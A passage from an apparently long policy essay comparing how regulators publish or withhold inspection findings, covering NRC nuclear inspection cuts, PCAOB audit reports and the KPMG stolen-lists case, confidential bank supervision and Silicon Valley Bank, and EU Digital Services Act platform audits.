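The overlap does not prove that the industry dictated the outcome. NRC staff had proposed the changes to White findings in June 2025, a month before the industry published its list, and both Congress and the president wanted lighter oversight. But King listed responsiveness to industry feedback among the advantages of the inspection cuts.

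Those cuts were large. King proposed the following yearly hours of direct inspection at a typical site:

| Area | Current hours | Proposed hours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Indicators, problem-solving and events | 327 | 165 | −49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

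The plan kept two resident inspectors at each site. Because of survey data and the industry's good performance, it also reduced the time for checking for boric acid corrosion, which caused the hole at Davis-Besse.

The commissioners approved the plan on March 25, 2026, with changes described in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). They kept a team inspection of how companies find and fix their own problems, which the staff had wanted to fold into other work, but made it smaller and less frequent. They also set a 175-hour engineering inspection for every three years, rather than the yearly one the staff had proposed. That averages about 58 hours a year, compared with 280 under the old program.

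Bradley Crowell, one of the five commissioners, had opposed making the engineering inspections less frequent without first reviewing the new program. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, he also pointed out that inspection hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. The cut is about 48% from that peak. In a CNN report, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), an NRC employee said that inspectors had made significant safety findings that the plants had missed.

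### Fewer public findings

The new threshold for Green findings has the most effect on what is published. Under the old rules, a problem could count as more than minor if it could become more serious. Since May 18, 2026, a finding has generally required some actual effect, such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system that could not do its job. Companies must still correct minor violations, but inspectors do not routinely describe them in public reports.

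The staff had a reasonable case for the change. Inspectors interpreted the old wording in different ways, and some regional offices recorded far more Green findings than others. The NRC's *Summary of the Staff's Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* pointed out that a Green finding could mean a harmless arithmetic error or a broken pump. The staff considered abolishing Green findings but decided against it.

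The NRC could have made its findings clearer without publishing fewer of them, by putting the harmless errors in a separate category. It adopted a small part of this idea. Inspectors can now list noteworthy problems that fall below the threshold, with a brief description and the company's file number for each. In rare cases, such as a large loss of safety margin, they can also record an error that had no actual effect as a finding, if headquarters agrees.

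The people who approved the change expected the public to see less. Weaver accepted in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that public reports would probably contain fewer Green findings, but thought oversight would remain effective. Crowell also voted for the new threshold, but warned that an unknown share of problems would now appear only in company files. He said INPO's work complements independent inspection but does not replace it. An NRC staff member filed a formal objection to the new threshold, but the agency did not publish the objection.

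Crowell told the Senate two months later that reducing transparency was the surest way to undermine public confidence in nuclear safety. He testified that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59 (Crowell, 2026, *Testimony of Bradley R. Crowell*). In a September 2026 letter, senators asked the agency to justify its changes to regulations and oversight (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

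### Did publication make reactors safer?

American reactors have become safer by several measures since the Reactor Oversight Process began. Scrams since 2020 have averaged about half their rate in the first five years, and events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years, according to King. These figures are better evidence than the number of Green findings, because a scram is hard to overlook, while the number of Green findings depends on inspectors' judgment and could fall if inspectors became more lenient. After the NRC retrained its inspectors in 2015, the findings they identified fell much more sharply than those revealed by equipment trouble.

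None of this isolates the effect of publication, because every plant had inspections, public findings and INPO ratings at the same time, and the old grades had been public too. King credited better maintenance, changes to plant equipment and additional backup systems, and did not mention publicity. The nuclear figures don't allow as clean a comparison as the one Matthew Johnson made for OSHA's press releases.

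The effect of publication is hard to isolate by comparing security findings with safety findings. The NRC stopped publishing security findings while it continued to publish safety findings, but it also changed how it rated security problems, and outsiders can't see the details. Researchers might learn more from the years when regional offices applied different thresholds for Green findings. They could check whether plants in the stricter regions later had fewer equipment failures, though those plants may also have had more thorough inspections.

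The new threshold could have been a useful test of whether publicity affects safety, because companies must still fix the minor problems that no longer count as findings. But the NRC cut inspection hours at about the same time. If safety gets worse before the agency completes its review, planned for December 2028, it will be hard to tell whether less publicity or fewer inspection hours caused the decline.

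## Audit firms and banks: delayed publication and confidential supervision

American nuclear plants have one inspector that publishes its findings and another that keeps them secret. US law combines the two approaches in its inspection reports on firms that audit listed companies. Part of each report is published as soon as the report is final, and the rest only if the firm fails to fix its problems within a year. Bank regulators keep nearly everything confidential because they fear that bad news about a bank could destroy it.

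### How the board inspects auditors

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. The energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002 after their auditor approved badly misleading accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the act, reprinted in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the board must inspect a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer.

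The "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) audit companies that make up about 80% of the stock market's value. National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now* describes two parts of an inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Inspectors examine the whole firm, including its leadership, its training and how it pays its partners. They also review 50 to 60 individual audits at each Big Four firm every year, choosing mostly those that look risky. For each audit, they read the audit team's working papers and interview its members. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspections Procedures*, if inspectors still suspect a deficiency after discussing it with the firm, they describe it on a comment form, which the firm can answer in writing. The firm can also respond to a draft of the report, and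 the PCAOB must attach that response to the final version.

| Part of the report | Contents | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion | When the board releases the report |
| I.B | Other breaches of the board's standards or rules | When the board releases the report |
| I.C | Possible breaches of the rules on independence from clients | When the board releases the report |
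| II | Criticism of the firm's quality controls | Only if the firm does not repair the problem within 12 months |

Part I names the audit firm but not its client, so a shareholder can read that Deloitte performed an audit poorly without learning that the client was their own company.

A deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong, because an auditor who skips checks may still be right about an honest client. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, looked at 4,668 inspected audits from 2009 to 2022. The board had found 1,451 (31%) of them deficient, but only 37 led to a major correction of the company's accounts, according to NACD, the association of corporate directors. Inspectors check the auditor's work and do not audit the company again, so the industry goes too far when it infers that inspections confirmed 99% of the audit opinions.

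### A year to repair

The act bars the board from publishing criticism of a firm's quality controls if the firm addresses it "to the satisfaction of the Board" within 12 months of the report's date. A firm that disagrees with the board's decision can ask the SEC to review it. That review is also confidential, according to the PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*.

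The board judges whether the firm made enough effort and progress during the year, not whether its audits are now good. PCAOB staff examined decisions about 34 firms in *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*. Firms tended to succeed when they traced a problem to its cause and combined several remedies, such as compulsory new templates, training that ended with a test, and reviews by a second partner. They tended to fail when they repeated old training or offered assurances without records. In one example, only two of the seven partners who needed a course had attended it. A firm with a well-designed remedy could succeed despite bad results at the next inspection, but good results could not make up for a poorly designed remedy.

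This approach is defensible, since the next inspection covers only a sample of audits. But it lets a firm keep a criticism secret by running a convincing program, even if the program has not yet worked.

The delay is also much longer than a year. PCAOB staff set out the timetable for a large firm in slides from the summer of 2026:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| End of the financial year that the auditor examines | December 2024 |
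| Inspectors review the audits | April to August 2025 |
| Date of the inspection report | March 2026 |
| Target for releasing Part I | June 2026 |
| Deadline for repairs | March 2027 |
| Earliest target for deciding whether the repairs were good enough | July 2027 |

In the past, publication has come between four months and three years after the repair deadline. With a three-year delay, the public would learn in 2030 about weaknesses behind audits of 2024 accounts. The act sets deadlines for inspections but none for reports. According to *Responding to PCAOB State of Flux* (2021), by the consultancy StoneTurn, the board issued 344 reports in 2011 and only 46 in 2020. StoneTurn concluded that a large backlog had built up.

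### Deloitte in 2011

The board first used this power against a Big Four firm on October 17, 2011, when it published criticism of Deloitte's quality controls that the firm had not addressed to the board's satisfaction. The criticism came from a 2007 inspection, and the board had left it out of the public report it released in 2008, according to Compliance Week.

In the newly released passages, inspectors found that Deloitte's teams had too often relied on little more than the views of a client's managers to support important parts of an audit, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Unseals Deloitte Criticisms*. The inspectors thought the cause might be a firm culture that "allows, or tolerates" such audits, Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB faults Deloitte on audits* (2011) reported. Deloitte replied that the board had mischaracterized its practices, according to *PCAOB Eviscerates Deloitte*, a summary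 by the law firm Cooley.

Companies had reappointed Deloitte for about three years, including the worst of the financial crisis, without being able to read this. By the time they could, it described the firm as it had been four years earlier, and Deloitte could plausibly say that it had changed since.

Ernst & Young was more conciliatory when the board published its criticism of the firm. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Exposes Further Problems with Ernst & Young Audits*, the firm said it fully respected the board's view that some of its fixes had been insufficient. The board still uses its power to publish such criticism, and on September 1, 2026, the PCAOB (2026) added previously secret criticism to two earlier reports.

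### Did audits improve, and did clients leave?

Some countries, notably China, refused for years to let the board's inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux used this as a natural experiment, comparing foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. He found no such differences before inspections began, which makes the study fairly strong, although the countries that admitted inspectors may also have tightened their own supervision.

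Nemit Shroff's *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (2020) found that companies abroad raised more outside capital and invested more than comparable ones after the board had inspected their auditors and published the results. Presumably, lenders and investors trusted their accounts more. Neither study can separate the effect of publishing a report from the effect of the inspection itself.

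Audits can also improve because worse auditors leave the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that those that left tended to be worse than those that stayed.

Research on whether clients respond to the reports is more discouraging. Before 2002, audit firms reviewed one another and published an overall verdict. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman concluded in *Auditing the Auditors* (2010) that clients moved towards firms with better verdicts under the old system, but did not respond in the same way to the board's reports. An obvious explanation is that the new reports omitted what clients would most want to know, the overall verdict and the criticisms of quality controls. Albert Nagy's *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (2014) found that firms lost market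 share after the board released these confidential criticisms, which supports this explanation.

Losing clients does not necessarily lead a firm to do better audits. In December 2007 the board publicly censured Deloitte over a single audit. Jeff Boone, Inder Khurana and K. K. Raman (2015) found that over the next three years Deloitte had more trouble keeping and attracting clients, and its fees grew more slowly. They could not detect any change in the quality of its audits.

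The audit committees of company boards hire and dismiss auditors, which makes them the readers with the most power over an audit firm. In 2025, PCAOB staff interviewed more than 250 committee chairs, who said that inspection reports were useful for following a firm over time and comparing it with its rivals, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. A bad report is therefore fairly likely to reach the people who choose the auditor. But the reputational loss may be modest, because a large company has only four realistic choices of auditor and all four receive criticism.

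### KPMG and the stolen lists

KPMG's behavior is the best evidence that firms cared about their inspection results. KPMG had been doing badly in inspections and had hired a data analysis company to predict which audits the inspectors would choose. In 2015 it recruited Brian Sweet from the board's staff, and he brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year. According to the SEC, a senior partner told Sweet to remember where his paycheck came from.

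Sweet later received more lists through another former inspector KPMG had hired and a man who still worked at the board. In 2016 KPMG partners used one of these lists to re-review audits they had already signed, during the short period when the rules let a firm finish assembling its files. The scheme ended in early 2017, after someone inside KPMG reported it. The firm dismissed the people involved, and in 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle this case and another about staff who had cheated on training exams.

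Senior partners are unlikely to have risked their careers over a report that nobody read. They clearly feared a bad result, though perhaps more because of pressure from the regulators and their own standing within the firm than because clients might leave. Yet they put their effort into the files that inspectors were about to read, much as some restaurants in Los Angeles may have aimed for a score of exactly 90. If nobody had reported them, KPMG's published results would have improved while most of its audits stayed the same.

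### The attempt to abolish the board

In April 2025 Republicans on a House committee drafted a bill to close the PCAOB and hand its work to the SEC, as CPA Practice Advisor (2026) noted. The House passed the proposal as part of that year's tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it after its parliamentarian advised that it did not belong in a budget measure.

The SEC also changed the board's leadership and budget. The chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, apparently at the SEC chairman's request (Canadian Accountant). The SEC then cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and the chair's pay by 52% (CFO Dive). In January 2026 it appointed a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at Ernst & Young, and three other new members (SEC (2026) press release). The board has approved a further cut to $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's consent (Umesh (2026),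 *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The board completed 27% fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in 2024 (Cornerstone Research, *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*).

Despite all this, the board kept publishing its reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires it to, whereas OSHA's press releases depended on officials who wanted to issue them. It is harder to say whether the contents of the board's reports are still reliable.

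### An improbable improvement

On August 13, 2026, the board released its reports on the 2025 inspections. The share of Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency had fallen to 8%, from 20% the year before and 26% in 2023 (Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5%.

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the board for 12 years, raised doubts about the results in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Based on the recent trend, he would have expected a rate of 14% to 17%. He calculated that the odds of a fall this large happening by chance were about 1 in 14,000. In 2025 all four reports were dated the same day in February, but the 2026 reports were dated from May 21 to July 22, with Ernst & Young's last. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded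 the board to remove findings that its staff had proposed. He also asked whether Logothetis had stepped aside from decisions about his old firm.

His calculation rules out luck, but the improvement could reflect better audits, softer inspectors, or a change in which audits the inspectors picked. The audit industry took the results as evidence of real progress (Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026)). Flook notes that preliminary findings in 2025, before the new members arrived, already pointed to improvement. But audit regulators around the world found problems in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025, slightly more than in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Affiliates of the same large networks did those audits, though regulators' standards differ.

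Some improvement was probably real, but outsiders cannot tell how much. The act that requires publication of the final report also keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret. Audit committees can ask their auditors for the drafts, as Kramer recommends in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, and Congress could probably demand them.

### Moving inspections towards the secret part

Logothetis wants inspectors to focus more on each firm's system of quality control and less on individual audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspection program*. He argues that poor training or weak supervision causes many bad audits at once. The shift makes sense as a way of finding problems, but it could leave the public with less to read, because criticism of quality controls is the part of an inspection report that the act keeps secret if the firm fixes the defects.

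Under the approach in the staff slides, inspectors at a large firm with lower risks would review 10 to 25 audits chosen in the usual way, plus some targeted ones, so the public part could be based on a much smaller sample. The slides also propose leaving less significant breaches out of reports, much as the NRC did in 2026. Readers would learn more in other respects, because reports would label the worst audits "Audit Failure" and include some significant findings that they now omit. The board has not adopted these ideas.

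The board has already weakened the new quality control standard on which the plan depends. The 2024 version would have required the largest firms to have an outsider assess their quality controls. The board dropped that requirement in September 2026, after audit firms complained about the cost of the standard (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*). George Botic, the only remaining member of the board that had approved the original, objected, according to Accounting Today. The SEC approved the amended standard on November 2 (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*).

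### Why bank ratings are secret

Examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) work full time at the largest American banks. They attend meetings, read internal reports and send the bank written demands to fix problems, called "matters requiring attention". Anthropic has compared its outside evaluators to these examiners.

Regulators also rate every bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether it can pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. The initials give the rating its name, CAMELS. Federal rules treat the ratings and examination reports as the regulator's property. A bank may not reveal its rating to the public, even if it is excellent, and a deliberate leak can be a crime. The Freedom of Information Act also exempts examination reports from disclosure.

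The main argument for keeping bank ratings secret is that a bad rating could start a run. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 million and holds $20 million in cash and $85 million in sound loans. It can pay everyone if it has time to collect the loans. If it has to sell them quickly at 80% of their value, it raises $68 million, for a total of $88 million with the cash, and the last depositors in line lose $12 million. Each depositor who expects the others to withdraw therefore has good reason to withdraw first, and a poor rating could make everyone expect withdrawals. An audit firm faces no comparable risk, since its clients usually leave one at a time and it can recover from losing some of them.

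Bankers and examiners add that secrecy encourages candor, as the nuclear industry also argues. But a 1989 law requires regulators to publish formal enforcement orders and ratings of how well banks serve poorer neighborhoods. About 98% of banks pass the neighborhood rating, a result similar to San Diego's restaurant grades.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank is a hard test for the argument about runs. It lent to technology companies and held their deposits, about 94% of which exceeded the federal insurance limit. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

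On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more on the morning of March 10, when regulators closed the bank.

Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, with many of the confidential letters. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In November 2021 examiners had criticized its plans for raising cash in an emergency. In the summer of 2022 they concluded that it was not well managed and began to prepare an enforcement agreement. They had not issued the agreement when the bank collapsed.

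Secrecy did not prevent the run but may have delayed it, and the delay was harmful if the bank's losses grew in the meantime. Nobody can know whether publishing the downgrade in August 2022 would have led large depositors to leave gradually and shareholders to demand changes, or caused the same panic seven months earlier. The bank's own accounts already showed unrealized losses on its bonds almost as large as its capital, and few depositors had reacted.

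Publishing the ratings would not have solved the problem either. Examiners still rated the bank's liquidity as satisfactory in 2022, despite their own criticism, so the rating would have reassured depositors about the danger that destroyed the bank. But secrecy protected the supervisors as well as the bank, because no legislator or journalist could ask why so many findings remained open or why the agreement was taking so long.

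### Publishing stress tests

Regulators have published alarming news about named banks without causing a run. In early 2009, during the financial crisis, they estimated how much the 19 largest American banking companies would lose in a deeper recession. They published the results for each bank on May 7. Ten banks needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital. Markets calmed, and most of the banks raised the money from private investors.

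The government had promised to supply any capital that a bank could not raise itself, so banks with a shortfall had a way to fill it. The numbers were also believable. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino concluded in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010) that investors had largely guessed which banks would need capital, but learned from the size of the shortfalls.

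European regulators' stress tests of 91 banks in July 2010 were less convincing. Only seven banks failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by November the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of the country's banks.

The Federal Reserve still publishes the results of yearly stress tests, but Silicon Valley Bank had grown so fast that it would not have faced its first test until 2024. The main scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates, so a test that year would have missed the bank's biggest problem.

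### The dispute over supervisory secrecy

Since 2025 banks have been among the most vocal critics of confidential supervision, mainly where secrecy protects the regulator. Banks may not reveal their ratings, so they cannot contest them publicly. Cryptocurrency companies complained that examiners had quietly pressed banks to drop them as customers, and in February 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) released 790 pages of correspondence on the subject.

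Bank associations sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 for keeping its stress test models secret. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and each year's scenarios for public comment. Barr opposed this because banks could then arrange their assets to suit the test. The banks have a fair point that a secret standard is hard to challenge, but Barr's worry is also reasonable, given how KPMG used its lists.

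None of these proposals would publish the ratings, and regulators have meanwhile made adverse ratings and findings less common. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit formal criticism mostly to practices that could cause material financial harm. In November the Federal Reserve decided that a large bank company with one "deficient" rating out of three could still count as well managed. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had only one deficient rating in August 2022, so it could have counted as well managed under this rule.

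### What the 12-month rule buys

The rule for auditors rewards a firm for repairing a problem that inspectors have already found, which neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy does. Suppose that the invented company from the deterrence model, whose expected reputational loss from a published finding was $25 million, can repair the problem for $10 million. Assume that the regulator catches a failure to repair 80% of the time, and ignore fines and later inspections.

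| Policy | Expected cost if the firm repairs | Expected cost if it does not | Does repairing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 25 + 10 = 35 | 25 | No |
| Publish only if unrepaired | 10 | 0.8 × 25 = 20 | Yes |
| Never publish | 10 | 0 | No |

Publishing findings immediately harms the firm before it starts fixing the problems, so it needs another reason to pay for the fixes, such as the next inspection. If the findings stay secret permanently, the regulator has to pressure the firm itself, and at Silicon Valley Bank it acted too slowly.

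However, under the 12-month rule, a firm that expects to lose only $10 million over a defect, instead of at least $25 million, has less reason to prevent it. Clients also keep relying on the firm while it makes the repairs. The law's one-year grace period accounts for only part of the delay in publication. The rest comes from slow reports and decisions, as in Deloitte's case, and the board could speed up both without weakening the incentive to repair defects.

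## Audits that online platforms and employers using hiring software must publish

Nuclear plants, audit firms and banks face inspectors who work for a regulator. A newer kind of law requires companies to hire an outside auditor and publish the findings. The European Union has required this of the largest online platforms since 2023. New York City began requiring it of employers that use automated hiring tools the same year, and Illinois has chosen a similar arrangement for frontier AI developers. This lets a government with few experts get many companies checked, but each company picks and pays its auditor, as factories did in Gujarat.

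### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets stricter rules for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services. They must, among other things, keep a public library of the advertisements they show, and assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

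Articles 37 and 42 of the act set out how the audits work:

1. At least once a year, the company pays an independent auditor to check whether it meets these duties.
2. The auditor gives an opinion, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. An auditor who cannot reach an opinion has to explain why, according to the text of the act in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.
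3. The company has a month to reply to the recommendations. It can reject one, but must give its reasons and describe what it will do instead.
4. The company must publish the audit report and its reply within three months of receiving the audit, along with its own risk assessment.

The company may redact confidential information and anything that could endanger security or harm users, but it cannot block publication. The Commission and the national regulator receive the complete report with the reasons for each redaction. The public does not see those reasons. For example, Google (2025) labeled its published reply to its auditor a "Non-Confidential Version", and readers cannot check whether its redactions were necessary.

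The reports come out fairly quickly, much sooner than the reports on American audit firms. Google's second audit covered the year to May 2025, and the company published it that November.

### Three rounds of reports

Nineteen services published the first audits in late 2024. Three of the Big Four accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The second round followed a year later. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two.

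| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative opinion overall | 16 | 19 |

Two more services, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published an audit by December 2025. Because the Commission designates services by name, anyone could see that their reports were missing.

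KPMG describes the change between the rounds as steady improvement. Platforms probably did improve somewhat, since they fixed simple problems such as missing summaries of their terms. But the percentages leave out every duty on which the auditor gave no opinion. If an auditor gives a negative opinion on a duty one year and no opinion on it the next, the share of negative opinions falls even if the company has fixed nothing.

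The overall opinions are almost useless to the public because nearly every platform gets a negative one. San Diego's restaurant grades had a similar problem, since nearly every restaurant had an A. In practice, one negative opinion on one duty has been enough to make a platform's overall opinion negative. The opinions on individual duties are more informative. In 2025, for instance, 43% of the reports had a negative opinion on whether the platform promptly told people what it had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision.

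Comparing platforms is still difficult. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in 2024 but had the highest share of negative opinions in 2025. This change may be partly due to KPMG's counting method. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every duty in that article. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how eight platforms' audits covered the duty to let users label their posts as advertising, and found large differences in what the auditors had documented.

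The third round of reports began to appear in late November 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), two journalists at Tech Policy Press, call the reports "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Tech Policy Press has built a searchable library of the reports that people can query through an AI assistant. The library could help more people notice a bad finding, but outsiders had to build it.

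### Duties that auditors would not judge

Researchers have complained more about duties that the auditors skipped than about redactions. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that in the first round, EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. The auditors argued that the Commission, which was already investigating both platforms, might have evidence they had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes both firms, had advised auditors to withhold their opinions in many such cases. Albert thinks the auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

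Holznagel has the stronger argument, especially since another auditor did what EY and KPMG said they could not. He points out that no provision of the act lets auditors skip assessing a duty because a regulator is investigating it, and that EY itself reported full cooperation from Facebook. The act does allow for auditors who cannot reach an opinion, which gives the two firms a partial defense.

That auditor was FTI Consulting, which X (formerly Twitter) hired for the first round. The Commission had opened a case against X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks. FTI judged X's compliance with its systemic risk duties anyway, and was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on them. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation algorithm, content moderation and advertising affected the risks. X told FTI that it had separately assessed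 the risks from its use of data, but never produced the assessment. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. FTI criticized X for counting this policy only as a safeguard, because it thought the policy could create risks too.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no opinion on the duties the Commission was investigating. The shopping site AliExpress was the only other platform from the first round to change auditors.

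Albert thinks X replaced an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. X may have had other reasons, but the public record now looks better for X than it did in 2024, as KPMG gave no negative opinion on any of X's duties in the second round. Other auditors can also see from this case that candor can lose them a client.

### What the auditors tested

Many of the act's duties are vague. For example, platforms must suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content, so an auditor has to decide what "frequently" means before judging whether the platform complies. EY mostly avoided such decisions in its audit of Facebook. Its report repeated the wording of the law and, where Facebook's owner Meta had its own definition, used that. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. As Holznagel argues, an auditor who works this way ends up checking whether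 the company follows its own reading of the law.

The reports did at least make some of those readings public. For example, Facebook starts suspending people after seven violations in a year, and the first suspension lasts 24 hours. Holznagel found this surprisingly lenient, and legislators and campaigners can now quote it.

The auditors were most cautious about recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see. The act gives auditors access to the data they need to examine these systems. EY compared YouTube's code and documentation with what the company had told users about the main factors in its recommendations, but declined to give any assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in their reports.

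Later events suggest that auditors missed real violations. The act requires large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting once a user had chosen it, but EY did not mention the problem. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, then sued Meta and won, and Meta had to change both apps in the Netherlands (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

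The other case is Stripchat, a pornography site and the only service with an entirely positive audit in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the Commission announced preliminary findings that Stripchat and three similar sites had broken the act. It criticized their risk assessments and their practice of checking age only by asking visitors to confirm it (Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*). Preliminary findings can change, and the audit covered an earlier period, but a parent who relied on the audit would have had the wrong impression of the site.

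FTI audited Pornhub, one of the other three sites. According to Scott and Jahangir, FTI has now rated it non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. Pornhub still refuses to check ages across its whole site, arguing that checks would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe alternatives. The finding was blunt, public and probably correct, but it did not change the company's conduct. Pornhub has little reputation to lose with the people who object, and a negative opinion carries no penalty unless the Commission brings a case.

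### How the Commission used X's audit

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users about whose identity X had verified, that its advertising library was inadequate, and that it had obstructed researchers who wanted data.

The audit played a small part in the case. The Commission had sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024, two months before X submitted its first audit. The Commission relied mainly on its own tests and on outside research. The tests showed that X made people wait 200 seconds for each report from the advertising library, although the system could deliver a report in 15 seconds. Researchers searched the library for a sample of advertisements that French users had seen and found only 58% of them.

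X argued in its defense that the auditor, FTI, had reached a positive conclusion on the advertising library. In its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the European Commission replied that audits inform its work but that it need not accept them "at face-value". It then quoted the audit against X. The act requires platforms to let other software retrieve data from the library automatically, but FTI received an error message when it tried to do this. FTI also wrote that the search results were "overly challenging for the average user".

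FTI's positive conclusion is hard to explain given that test. The details of the test were more useful to the Commission than FTI's opinion. If FTI had reported only grades, the Commission would not have had those details, which would have helped X.

X also complained that using its risk assessments as evidence against it would create bad incentives, presumably because companies would then write less in them. This argument resembles the nuclear industry's argument for secrecy, but it carries less weight here because the law already requires companies to publish the assessments.

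The Commission did not publish its decision on X, but the US House Judiciary Committee, whose Republican leaders oppose the act, released it in January 2026. Fabbri notes that the Commission generally presumes that the evidence in its cases should stay confidential, and argues that this presumption is hard to justify when outside researchers could reproduce most of the evidence.

X, its parent company X.AI Holdings and Elon Musk filed three court challenges in February 2026 (heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*). X still agreed to improve the library and give researchers better access, and the Commission approved its plan on July 16. X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit of them. This time it must carry out every recommendation the auditor makes. The Board for Digital Services, which represents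 the national regulators, had considered the plan's audit measures insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). In response, the Commission clarified several points that X must take into account.

### Other cases and the future of the European audits

The Commission's later cases have relied more on the companies' risk assessments. It fined Temu €200 million after finding that the company had described the risks of online shopping in general instead of those on its own site. In preliminary findings against Meta, it called the company's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". EY had given no opinion on Facebook's risk assessment in the first round, so no one could have learned of this problem from its audit.

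In 2025 the Commission and national authorities reviewed the first round of audits and risk assessments to identify the most common risks across the EU, according to *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025). This is a reasonable use of them, but it puts little pressure on any one company.

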